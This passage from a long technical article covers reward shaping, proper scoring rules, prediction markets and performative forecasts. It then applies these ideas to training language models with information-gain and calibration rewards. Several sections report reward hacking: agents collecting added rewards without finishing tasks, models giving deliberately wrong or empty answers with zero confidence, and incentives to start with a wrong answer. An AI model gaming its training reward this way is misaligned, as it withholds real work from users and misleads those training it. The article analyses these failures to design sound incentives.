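where Φₜ is the potential in force at time t. Bahrpeyma explains the condition as one of timing. The potential that pays the learner for arriving at a state must also be the one that charges it for leaving. If so, the middle terms still cancel, and only −Φ₀(s₀) is left, apart from a final part that vanishes or that the learner can't affect.

Suppose a designer raises Φ(B) from 5 to 8 just after the learner arrives at B. The learner gained 0.9 × 5 on arriving but loses 8 on leaving, so the return from finishing drops by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, to −3.8. Quitting now gives a higher return, −1.5.

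This mistake is easy to make in programs that store past moves and train on them repeatedly. Updating only one half of a stored shaping term breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both halves with the latest potential restores the ordinary fixed form, but the reward then changes slightly after every update. Bahrpeyma treats the effect on training as an open problem. He also cautions that if the potential depends on something other than the state and the time, such as the learner's own value estimates, the guarantee applies to an enlarged process that includes those quantities, but not automatically to the original process.

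Another way to make a bonus safe is to take it back later. Generalized reward matching, a 2024 method that Bahrpeyma reviews, does this with bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. With a discount factor of 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 two moves later takes a deduction of 1/0.9², or about 1.23. The method must recover every bonus in full before the episode ends. Unlike a function of two successive states, its terms can depend on the whole history of past bonuses.

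### Several learners at once

When several learners act in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so its policies have no single ranking. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each learner, from which no learner can gain by changing only its own.

Lu and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each player has a different potential. If all the other players keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary decision process, so by the single-learner theorem shaping does not change its best responses. This is true for each player, so the same sets of policies are mutual best responses with or without shaping. Conversely, if a player's added term is not of the potential form, it changes an equilibrium in some game.

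The condition on end states matters here too. Grześ considers a game in which the first player chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two players receive 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Under the original rewards, no equilibrium leads to a mismatch, because the first player could switch to the safe branch. But if the game stops after two moves and the mismatch state has a large enough potential, deliberately mismatching becomes an equilibrium.

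### What else is safe when the environment is fixed

A designer who knows the transition probabilities, and knows they will stay the same, can also use changes that the converse rules out. One is successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues define as any change to the rewards for the possible next states that leaves their average unchanged for each state and action.

Suppose we change the delivery robot's rewards for taking the short road from 10 at the depot and 0 in the ditch to 5 at the depot and 20 in the ditch. The average is still 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. The added term averages zero for every action, so it doesn't change the expected return of any policy. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value, since those transitions never occur.

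Skalse and colleagues prove that successor redistributions are exactly the reward changes that preserve the expected return of taking any action and then following a given policy. Potential shaping shifts those returns by the same amount for all actions in a state. Combinations of the two are exactly the changes that preserve a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β.

Successor redistribution is no longer safe once the probabilities change. Suppose flooding raises the chance of landing in the ditch to one half. Under the original reward, the short road is now worth 5 and the long road is worth 9, so the robot should take the long road. Under the redistributed reward, the short road is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5, so the robot takes the short road.

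The error can be arbitrarily large. Rewards of −50 at the depot and 240 in the ditch also average 8 at the old odds, but 95 at the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, a redistribution that was harmless before the change can produce any average reward afterwards. Potential shaping avoids this error because its terms cancel along every path, however likely the path is.

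The widest freedom comes from asking only that the best policies stay the best. Skalse and colleagues call a change from reward R₁ to reward R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function Ψ of states such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a was an optimal action under R₁. The expectation is over the next state S′. The function Ψ gives the value of each state under the new reward when the learner acts optimally. The inequality means that no action can do better than Ψ(s), and the equality means that the old optimal actions, and only those, achieve it.

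We can build such a reward by choosing any values for Ψ, setting the rewards of the optimal actions so that equality holds, and setting the rewards of all other actions anywhere below the value that would give equality. In the example with A and B, we can set Ψ to zero everywhere. Moving to B and finishing then have a reward of zero, and quitting can have any negative reward, such as −0.001 or −1,000,000. The robot's bonus of 8.5 for staying parked is also an optimality-preserving transformation, even though it changes the order of the other two options. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other changes preserve the set of optimal policies in a fixed environment.

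This freedom is of little use for designing hints, because using it requires already knowing which actions are optimal. Designers can try to estimate this during training. ADOPS, a 2025 method that Bahrpeyma describes, uses the learner's current estimates to adjust an exploration bonus so that actions that look worse for the real task still look worse with the bonus. On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while corrections based on potentials did not. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about the policies that training settles on, whereas the shaping theorem needs no assumption about the learner.

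### Keeping or dropping the guarantee in 2026

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* presents VLM-PBRS, a system that keeps the guarantee even when its hints are unreliable. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, compares pairs of images of a robot arm and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these choices. The system scales the score to between 0 and 0.9 and uses it as the potential, which it sets to zero at terminal states. When it updates the potential, it also recomputes the shaping rewards for stored moves.

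The hints were often wrong. On two of the seven tasks, the vision-language model did no better than chance, but returns were no lower than without shaping. In a separate door-opening test, the researchers made every comparison wrong, so the potential favoured states further from the goal, but the learner still learned the task. Adding a similarly learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning good policies on three of the five tasks in the main comparison. The theorem predicts this difference because errors in a directly added reward, unlike errors in a potential, can change which policy is best.

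In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model writes code that rewards a learner for steps such as picking up a key. The rewards need not form a difference of potentials, which gives the model more freedom but loses the guarantee. On a puzzle that requires crossing a gap in a field of lava, learners succeeded 38% of the time with rewards written in a single attempt and 64% without added rewards, though results varied widely between training runs. One recurring fault was "reward flooding", where the learner accumulates added rewards without completing the task, as in the bicycle example.

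Success rates alone can't show that a reward made the wrong policy best, because training can also fail when the incentives are right. Rewards that lack the guarantee can still be useful. On a larger puzzle with a key and a locked door, learners without added rewards succeeded 2.3% of the time, while those with rewards that the language model had revised after short trial runs succeeded 97.6% of the time. The system flags flooding when the average reward in a trial run exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. This check sometimes raises false alarms, and it can detect a bad incentive only after a learner has begun to act on it.

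## Are the two freedoms the same?

We can add any term that depends only on the outcome to a forecaster's score without changing the forecaster's incentives, but the only term we can safely add to a reinforcement learner's reward is a discounted difference of potentials. Both results rest on the constant-expectation principle, and we can check whether one is a special case of the other by writing forecasting as a one-step decision problem. We deduce this comparison from the two theorems rather than taking it from the literature.

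### Forecasting as a one-step decision

The question put to the forecaster is the state, her report p is the action, and the outcome x is the next state, where the episode ends. The reward is the score S(p, x). Unlike the delivery robot's actions, the forecaster's actions all have the same transition probabilities, because the chance of rain is q whatever she reports.

Now add an outcome-only term h(x), and let m be its average, Σ q(x)h(x). Then

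h(x) = m + [h(x) − m].

The forecaster gets m whatever she reports, so it is a constant for the question. The part in brackets averages zero for every report, so it is a successor redistribution. When the weather service subtracted the 0.2 forecast's log score, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 0.7 expected this to add 1.19 to her score. In this case m is therefore 1.19, and the part in brackets is 0.42 if it rains and −0.97 if it doesn't.

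A successor redistribution can stop being safe when the transition probabilities change, as it did for the robot after the flood. An outcome-only term stays safe because a change in q changes m by the same amount for every report. At a belief of 0.4, for example, m is 0.78 and the remainder again averages zero. If reports could affect the weather, each report would have its own m, and the forecaster would have a reason to favour reports with a high m.

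We can also write h in the potential form, with a potential of zero at the question and h(x)/γ at each outcome. An outcome-only term is therefore an end-state potential of the kind Grześ's condition rules out. It leaves the forecaster's incentives unchanged here only because the forecaster can't choose the outcome.

### Why neither freedom contains the other

In the one-step problem, shaping with a potential of zero at the outcomes adds only the constant −Φ(question). Terms that depend only on the outcome include that constant and every rain bonus, so they allow more changes here than this shaping does.

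In longer problems, shaping allows terms that depend on the learner's actions, such as the extra reward for moving from state A to state B, which a later penalty offset. The outcome-only theorem doesn't cover such a term, because it applies only when the learner can't influence what the term depends on.

The two theorems differ because a scoring rule has to work for every belief q but only when the report can't affect the outcome, whereas a shaping term has to work however the report affects it. Suppose a report could raise the chance of rain by d. The expected value of h would then rise by d × [h(rain) − h(dry)], which is zero for every d only if h(rain) = h(dry). In a one-step problem, therefore, only a constant can be added without changing incentives. With more steps, a later penalty can offset an earlier reward, so differences of potentials can be added too.

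A term is safe across a set of situations only if it is safe in each of them, so adding situations can shorten the list of safe terms but never lengthen it.

| Where the added term must be safe | Safe terms |
|---|---|
| One environment with known, fixed probabilities | Potential shaping combined with successor redistribution |
| One-step problems with any probabilities, where the learner can't affect the outcome | Any function of the outcome |
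| One-step problems where the learner may affect the outcome in any way | A constant for each question |
| Every environment | Potential shaping with zero potential at the end |

### A market built from differences of scores

The economist Robin Hanson designed a prediction market that uses both ideas. Chen and Vaughan (2010) describe it in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*. The market always displays a forecast p, which any trader can replace with another forecast p′. Once the outcome x is known, the trader receives S(p′, x) − S(p, x), the new forecast's score minus the old one's.

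A trader who trades only once cannot control the existing forecast. For her, the subtracted score depends only on the outcome, so under a strictly proper rule she does best by moving the forecast to her own belief. The table shows three trades under the log score, paid at $100 per unit of score.

| Trader | Change in the forecast of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 to 0.6 | $18.2 | −$22.3 |
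| Ben | 0.6 to 0.8 | $28.8 | −$69.3 |
| Cleo | 0.8 to 0.7 | −$13.4 | $40.5 |
| Total | 0.5 to 0.7 | $33.6 | −$51.1 |

The payments telescope across the whole market, as shaping terms do along a path. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the organiser pays only the last forecast's score minus the first one's, however many people trade. With N outcomes and an even starting forecast, the organiser can lose at most $100 × ln N, or $69.3 here. Adding a term to S that depends only on the outcome changes no payment, because every trade adds and subtracts it once.

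The score of the current forecast acts as the potential, except that nothing cancels it at the end. The organiser wants the final score to remain because it rewards the traders for leaving an accurate forecast.

The same market can also sell shares that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs. A purchase costs C(after) − C(before), where C is a function of the number of shares sold. Chen and Vaughan call C a potential function. Ana's trade becomes a purchase of 40.5 rain shares for $22.3. She gains $18.2 if it rains and loses the $22.3 if it doesn't. If she sold the shares back before anyone else traded, she would get back exactly the $22.3 she paid.

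Chen and Vaughan's argument for honesty applies to a "myopic" trader, who considers only the current trade. A trader who plans to trade again can influence the score that her later trade subtracts. Suppose Ana believes the chance of rain is 0.8. If she moves the forecast straight from 0.5 to 0.8, she expects to earn $19. If she first moves it to 0.2, and Ben takes this as evidence and moves it to 0.1, she can then move it to 0.8 and expect to earn $72 in total. Given her belief, the extra $53 is Ben's expected loss.

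Some newer markets also let traders influence the outcome. In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the accumulated evidence can determine how the market pays out. A trader might then gain by withholding evidence, so Hossain and colleagues design the payments to keep any such gain small.

### Rewards for information gained

Since 2025, researchers have used similar differences of log scores to train language models that search several times before answering. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't show which searches helped, so Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), reward each turn for making the correct answer more probable.

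After each turn t, IGPO computes ℓₜ, the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the correct answer. Turn t earns ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁. The last turn, T, earns F instead, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the agent's answer match the correct one, or a penalty if the format is wrong. Without discounting or rescaling, the total is

(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + … + (ℓ_T₋₁ − ℓ_T₋₂) + F = ℓ_T₋₁ − ℓ₀ + F.

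The agent can't affect ℓ₀, because the model computes it before the first search. But ℓ_T₋₁ depends on what the agent found, so it still gives the agent an incentive. The agent is like a trader who makes every trade in Hanson's market and earns the final log score minus the initial one.

For these rewards to be potential shaping, the last turn would also have to subtract ℓ_T₋₁, so that the final potential is zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026) sets the same condition on rewards for controlling a language-model agent. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that a potential may depend on the whole history so far, so potential shaping still applies as the transcript grows.

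The leftover incentive is usually useful, because evidence that makes the correct answer more probable tends to help the agent give it. In *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026), which applies the same idea to an agent that reads documents, the gains over a run totalled 4.06 on average when the agent answered correctly and 2.10 when it answered incorrectly.

Still, the two goals can conflict. Suppose the agent draws a one-word answer from its own probabilities and scores 1 if it is right. A cautious search always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6. A bold search gives it 0.95 on 70% of questions and 0.01 on the rest. The bold search is right more often, 66.8% of the time against 60%, but its average log probability is −1.42 against −0.51. Leaving out ℓ₀, which is the same for both, the average score plus the average log probability is −0.75 for the bold search and 0.09 for the cautious one. The less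 accurate search therefore gets the higher total. Subtracting the end term would put the more accurate search first again, and so would multiplying the gains by any weight below about 0.075.

### What rescaling does to the sum

IGPO also rescales its rewards. For each question it samples a group of runs, subtracts the group's average gain from every turn's gain, and divides by the standard deviation. If the average gain is μ, this subtracts (T − 1)μ from a run's total before the division, so the total depends on the number of searches, and a positive μ favours shorter runs. Subtracting 2 from the robot's reward for every move made it choose the short road for the same reason.

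Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A2TGPO*, object that adding up different numbers of rescaled gains makes the size of the training signal vary with the length of the run. Their method compares each gain only with gains at the same turn in other runs, then divides the sum of the gains still to come by the square root of their number. This makes the turns more comparable, but the intermediate values of ℓₜ no longer cancel because each turn's gain has a different divisor. Although the signal can therefore change the learner's incentives, the method improved on earlier ones by an average of about 1.7 points across seven question-answering benchmarks.

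The potential in IGPO also changes during training, because the model being trained supplies the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues recommend a fixed potential for their own shaping method, since the usual guarantee does not directly cover one that changes with the policy. Dou uses a frozen copy of the model for this reason. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy that is either frozen or refreshed from time to time.

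Dou's method does not carry later rewards back to earlier turns, so each turn is like a trader who trades once and is rewarded only for her own improvement to the forecast. A search that helps only in combination with a later one earns nothing, even though it would count towards the total over the whole run. Dou also gives the gains a weight of only 0.1 at first, rising to 0.3. In an experiment with a small model, training on the final answer alone reached a word-match score of 0.430 and then collapsed to zero, with every output in the wrong format. Training with the gains reached 0.518. The test covered one model and one dataset, with two runs per question in each comparison.

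### Other differences that resemble shaping

Some methods choose a different quantity as the potential, which changes what the end term rewards. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) first define a search's gain as the reduction in the model's uncertainty. They prove that these gains add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. The end term then rewards confidence, even in a wrong answer. They point out this danger and train on the probability of the correct answer instead.

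However, their training reward compares the model's probability after each search with its probability given no evidence, rather than with its probability after the previous search. These rewards would not telescope if a system simply added them over the turns. A document that raised the log probability by 2 could earn 2 each time the agent retrieved it, much as the simulated cyclist earned a reward for progress on every lap. If the reward were instead the change in log probability since the previous turn, retrieving the document again would earn nothing unless it raised the probability further.

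*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can run code to crop or enlarge part of an image. The method extracts one answer just before the model uses the tool and another afterwards, scores each as 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and rewards the difference. Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum, but the model could then gain by writing its answer early so that both extracted answers copied it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference.

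Feng and colleagues interpret the difference as potential shaping but claim no guarantee for the whole system. The model can influence both parts of the difference, because it writes the reasoning that leads to the earlier answer. The added term is 1 − 1 = 0 if the model would have been right without the tool, and 1 − (−1) = 2 if it reasons badly at first and corrects itself after using the tool. The final answer receives the same reward either way, so the added term alone creates an incentive to start with a wrong answer.

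A claim that incentives are unchanged therefore requires checking both ends of the sum. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) states such a theorem for rewards based on the quality of a model's reasoning. But in the paper's derivation, the rewards add up to a bonus for the finished response. The model determines that response, so telescoping alone does not show that the best policy stays the same.

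Another option is to use information gains without rewarding them. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses them to decide which partial runs to extend, but rewards only a correct final answer. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) goes back to turns that made the correct answer less probable and tries alternatives. Promising alternatives then appear more often in the training data than the model would produce them on its own, so the method gives them less weight when it assigns credit. This correction is exact only under idealised sampling, but no log probability enters the reward.

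### Relatives in auctions, teams and games

Economists use the same principle to get honest bids in auctions. Suppose an auctioneer gives a painting to whoever reports the highest value for it. Under Groves payments, each bidder receives the total value that the others report for the result, plus any amount h that depends only on the others' bids. If a bidder values the painting at 10 and the highest other bid is 7, winning is worth 10 + h to her and losing is worth 7 + h. In general, she wants to win exactly when her value is above the highest other bid, and bidding her true value achieves this whatever h is.

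The auctioneer can choose h to raise money. If h is minus the highest bid among the others, the winner pays 7 and the losers pay nothing, which is the second-price auction. In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved a converse that, like the one for shaping, depends on the guarantee holding in every case. If bidders' values can be anything, a rule that always chooses the result with the highest total value must use Groves payments to make honesty every bidder's best strategy.

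Difference rewards apply the idea to teams of learners. If every robot in a warehouse is rewarded for the total number of parcels delivered, one robot's contribution is hard to isolate. A designer can give each robot the team's total minus an estimate of what the total would have been if that robot had stood still. If the team delivers 50 parcels and would have delivered 47 without a particular robot, that robot earns 3. The 47 depends on the other robots but not on this robot's action, so this robot has the same incentives as under the team reward. Over several steps the incentives can change, because the other robots may react to what this robot did earlier.

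If a player's payoff changes by an amount that depends only on the other players' moves, that player's best responses stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria. Game theorists call the original and changed games strategically equivalent. The change can still affect which outcome is better for the players. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose we subtract 4 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates. Defecting is still better by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects, so both players still defect. But mutual cooperation now gives each of them −1, which is worse than the 1 they get from mutual defection, so they would no longer both be better off cooperating.

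## When does a harmless term become an incentive?

The outcome-only theorem assumes that a forecaster can't influence what she predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, when he supposed that neither the forecaster nor her employer "can influence the predicted event". But many forecasts do influence what they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a warning about a bank can lead its customers to withdraw their money. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. A bonus for an outcome then rewards the forecaster for bringing that outcome about.

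### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecaster's probability p that a new restaurant will survive its first year. An optimistic forecast attracts customers, so the restaurant survives with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. The only accurate forecast is p = 0.5, because no other value equals the survival probability it produces.

If q is the probability of survival, the expected Brier score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). With q = 0.3 + 0.4p, this becomes

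−0.3 + 0.2p − 0.2p²,

which is largest at p = 0.5. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the accurate forecast.

Now the newspaper adds 0.25 to her score if the restaurant survives. The expected bonus is 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.4p), which increases with her report. Her best report is now 0.75, which makes the true probability 0.6. Overstating the chance by 15 percentage points raises her expected total from −0.125 to −0.1125.

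Subtracting the score of a fixed forecast can do even more damage. The table compares the plain Brier score with three added terms that would each be harmless if the report had no influence.

| Added to the Brier score | Best report | Resulting chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 if the restaurant survives | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Minus the score of a fixed 0.5 forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
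| Minus the score of a fixed 0.2 forecast | 1 | 0.7 |

The 0.5 forecast gets the same score whether the restaurant survives or closes, so subtracting that score adds a constant. Subtracting the 0.2 forecast's score adds 0.64 if the restaurant survives and 0.04 if it closes, which gives the forecaster a strong reason to help it survive.

### Errors without any added term

The report in the first row is accurate only by coincidence. Suppose the restaurant is in a worse location, so that its chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.4p. The accurate forecast is then 1/3. But the expected Brier score is −0.2 − 0.2p², so the forecaster does best by reporting 0, even though the restaurant then has a 20% chance of survival. Her expected score is −0.2 if she reports 0 and −0.222 if she reports 1/3.

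She gains because the expected Brier score includes the term −q(1 − q), which is higher when the outcome is more predictable. An ordinary forecaster can't change this term, but a performative forecaster can raise it by pushing q towards 0 or 1, and may accept some inaccuracy to do so.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast in which another forecast has a higher expected score. It also proves that if the forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is both accurate and optimal.

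The two-outcome case shows why. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after a report of p. The expected score is the height at f(p) of the line that touches the curve G at p, or G(p) + (f(p) − p)G′(p). At an optimal report between 0 and 1, the derivative of this expression is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

The error on the left is zero only if a small change in the report has no effect on the event (f′(p) = 0) or the report is at the lowest point of G (G′(p) = 0). For the Brier score, that point is 0.5, which happened to be the accurate forecast for the first restaurant.

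For any number of outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues derive the bound

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ · ‖g(p)‖/γ,

where ‖Df(p)‖ is the strength of the report's influence, g(p) is the slope of G, and γ is its smallest curvature at p in any direction. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error in the reported probability is at most L|p − 1/2|, where L is the largest value of f′, ignoring its sign. The restaurant in the worse location reaches this limit, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

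An outcome-only term changes the bound because it changes the slope of G but not its curvature. If the event adds k to the score, the limit becomes L|p − 1/2 + k/2|. In the first example, k = 0.25 and the best report is 0.75, so the limit is 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15, which is how much the forecaster overstated the chance. Multiplying the whole score by a positive constant is still harmless, because it scales the slope and the curvature equally.

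The right outcome-only term can correct the error. For the restaurant in the worse location, a survival bonus of 1/3 moves the lowest point of G to 1/3 and makes the accurate forecast optimal. But the newspaper can choose this bonus only if it already knows the forecast it wants.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, where the forecast had a randomly chosen linear influence on the outcome probabilities. In 948 simulations with the Brier score, the distance between the optimal report and the resulting distribution averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. This is a toy model, but it shows that errors can be large without an unusual choice of influence.

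A different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired for yes-or-no events. If G(p) = exp(Kp), its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K, so the error is f′(p)/K. Keeping the error to one percentage point when f′(p) = 0.4 requires K = 40. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 790 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2, so she has much less reason to be careful near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength.

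Even a forecaster who reports only accurate forecasts may have an incentive to influence events. In another of their examples, a published forecast affects whether customers rush to withdraw money from a bank, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published. The expected Brier score is −0.09 for 10% and 90%, and −0.24 for 60%. The forecaster therefore avoids 60% but is indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though a bank run is unlikely after the first and likely after the second. A bonus of 0.01 if the run happens is enough to make her prefer 90%.

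### Advice that steers a decision

A forecast can also influence events by changing someone's decision. Boeken and colleagues use the Brier score to restate a 2010 example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A manager funds whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A would succeed with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.25.

If the forecaster is honest, the manager funds A, and her expected Brier score is −0.25. If she reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the manager funds B, and her expected score is −0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25², or about −0.19. She gains by steering the manager to the project whose result is easier to predict. The manager could not detect the misreport from the results, because her forecast for B is accurate and the manager never finds out how A would have turned out.

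Adding a bonus for success would help here. Steering earns the forecaster 0.0625 more for accuracy but lowers the chance of success by 0.25, so any bonus above 0.25 makes honesty the better choice. The bonus now affects her choice, and it rewards the result the manager wants.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They show that, apart from some edge cases, a proper score for such advice must be affine in the decision maker's utility, meaning that for any given report, the score is a constant plus a non-negative multiple of the resulting utility. Such a score can strictly reward honesty about the expected utility of the recommended action, but not about other features of the prediction, such as the chance of a particular result.

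Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, but honest advice about the second earns a higher score because its results are more predictable. If we make the second action very slightly worse, advice about it will still score higher, so the expert will recommend the worse action. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme example in which the best action has m equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a standard quadratic score, an honest prediction earns 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

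They interpret the proper scores as sales of shares in the decision maker's project. Each share pays in proportion to the utility achieved, and the price per share rises as the expert buys more. She buys until the next share costs more than she expects it to pay, so her purchase reveals how much utility she expects. Owning shares also gives her a reason to recommend the best action. However, the decision maker must be able to put a number on the value of each outcome.

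An expert may also have personal reasons to care which decision follows from a forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who moves a ceremony from a park to a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough, when the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and using the hall is worth 0.05 to her. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.4, reporting slightly more than 0.5 worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.01 but gains her 0.05.

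Boutilier proposes a compensation rule that cancels this interest. Here, the mayor could pay the forecaster 0.05 whenever the ceremony stays in the park, but he would need to know how much the decision is worth to the forecaster. If the payment is 0.01 too small, she still gains by misreporting when her belief is less than 0.1 below the threshold. Boutilier derives general limits on such misreporting, which are tighter when G curves more sharply near the threshold.

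### Language models that state their confidence

Developers face the same problem when they train a language model to answer a question and state its confidence. The stated confidence can't change whether the answer is right, but the model also chooses the answer.

Suppose a model gives its best answer, which has probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence. Its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at p = 0.6. If the model instead gives a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, it scores 0. A training signal that rewards only calibration, meaning agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, therefore gives the model an incentive to be reliably wrong.

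Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 for a correct answer, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Once it has chosen an answer, the expected bonus is the same whatever confidence it states, so honest confidence is still best. The added term therefore changes the model's incentives when it chooses an answer, but not when it states its confidence.

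RLCR's reward also has the form that Oesterheld and Conitzer require. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward equals 2cx − c². It is as if the model bought 2c shares for a total of c², with each share worth 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

With the log score, a bonus of 1 is too small, as the table shows for a model that states its confidence honestly.

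| Chance of being right | Brier score | Brier score plus bonus of 1 | Log score | Log score plus bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.325 | 0.575 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.673 | −0.073 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.611 | −0.311 |
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No finite bonus completely removes the incentive to give up. With a bonus of λ, the expected reward changes with p, the chance of being right, at the rate λ + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is close enough to 0. A larger bonus only narrows the range in which giving up raises the expected reward, from p below about 65% with a bonus of 1 to p below about 1.8% with a bonus of 5.

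Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a 7-billion-parameter model, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model trained with RLCR was 62.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% for one trained only to answer correctly. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary training. On six other datasets the gaps were 0.21 and 0.46, so the model trained with RLCR was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

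They also trained the model that had reached 63.0% accuracy further, using the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. When they applied this training only to the part of the response after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. This restriction restores McCarthy's assumption, because training no longer changes how the model produces the answer it has to forecast.

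The log score plus 1 gives the model an incentive to give up, but training does not always lead it to do so. In a guessing game with five options, the model learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time. On the paragraph questions, its accuracy was 59.5%, and there was no sign of deliberate errors.

In a 2026 follow-up, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues found more cases where it did. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar set of paragraph questions. The table gives its accuracy under four rewards.

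| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier score makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. The last two rewards both reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, but the doubled Brier score did almost no harm on another.

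Tan and colleagues also give a test for any proper reward of this kind. The rate at which the expected honest reward rises with p is the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. Because the expected honest reward is convex in p, this difference is smallest at confidence 0. A designer therefore only has to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidence 0. In RLCR both earn 0, so 1 is the smallest bonus that passes.

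The log score can nearly pass the test too. When Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to about 0.19, giving up was worthwhile only on questions the model would almost never get right, and accuracy stayed normal. Limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 removes the remaining incentive to give up. But a reward that passes the test can still train a model badly. One reward that combined features of the Brier and log scores passed, but the model trained on it got 33% of easy mathematics problems right, compared with 53% for a model trained on correctness alone.

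In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the required confidence t, and the model either answers or abstains. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), so the model should answer exactly when p exceeds t.

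Their rewards are closely related to RLCR's. Multiplying all the rewards at target t by 1 − t does not change the model's best decisions. If a model with stated confidence c answers at every target below c, adding up these rescaled rewards over all targets gives c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one, which are half of RLCR's rewards. RLCR therefore trains a model for all possible users at once, much as the Brier score weights all thresholds equally in Schervish's representation.

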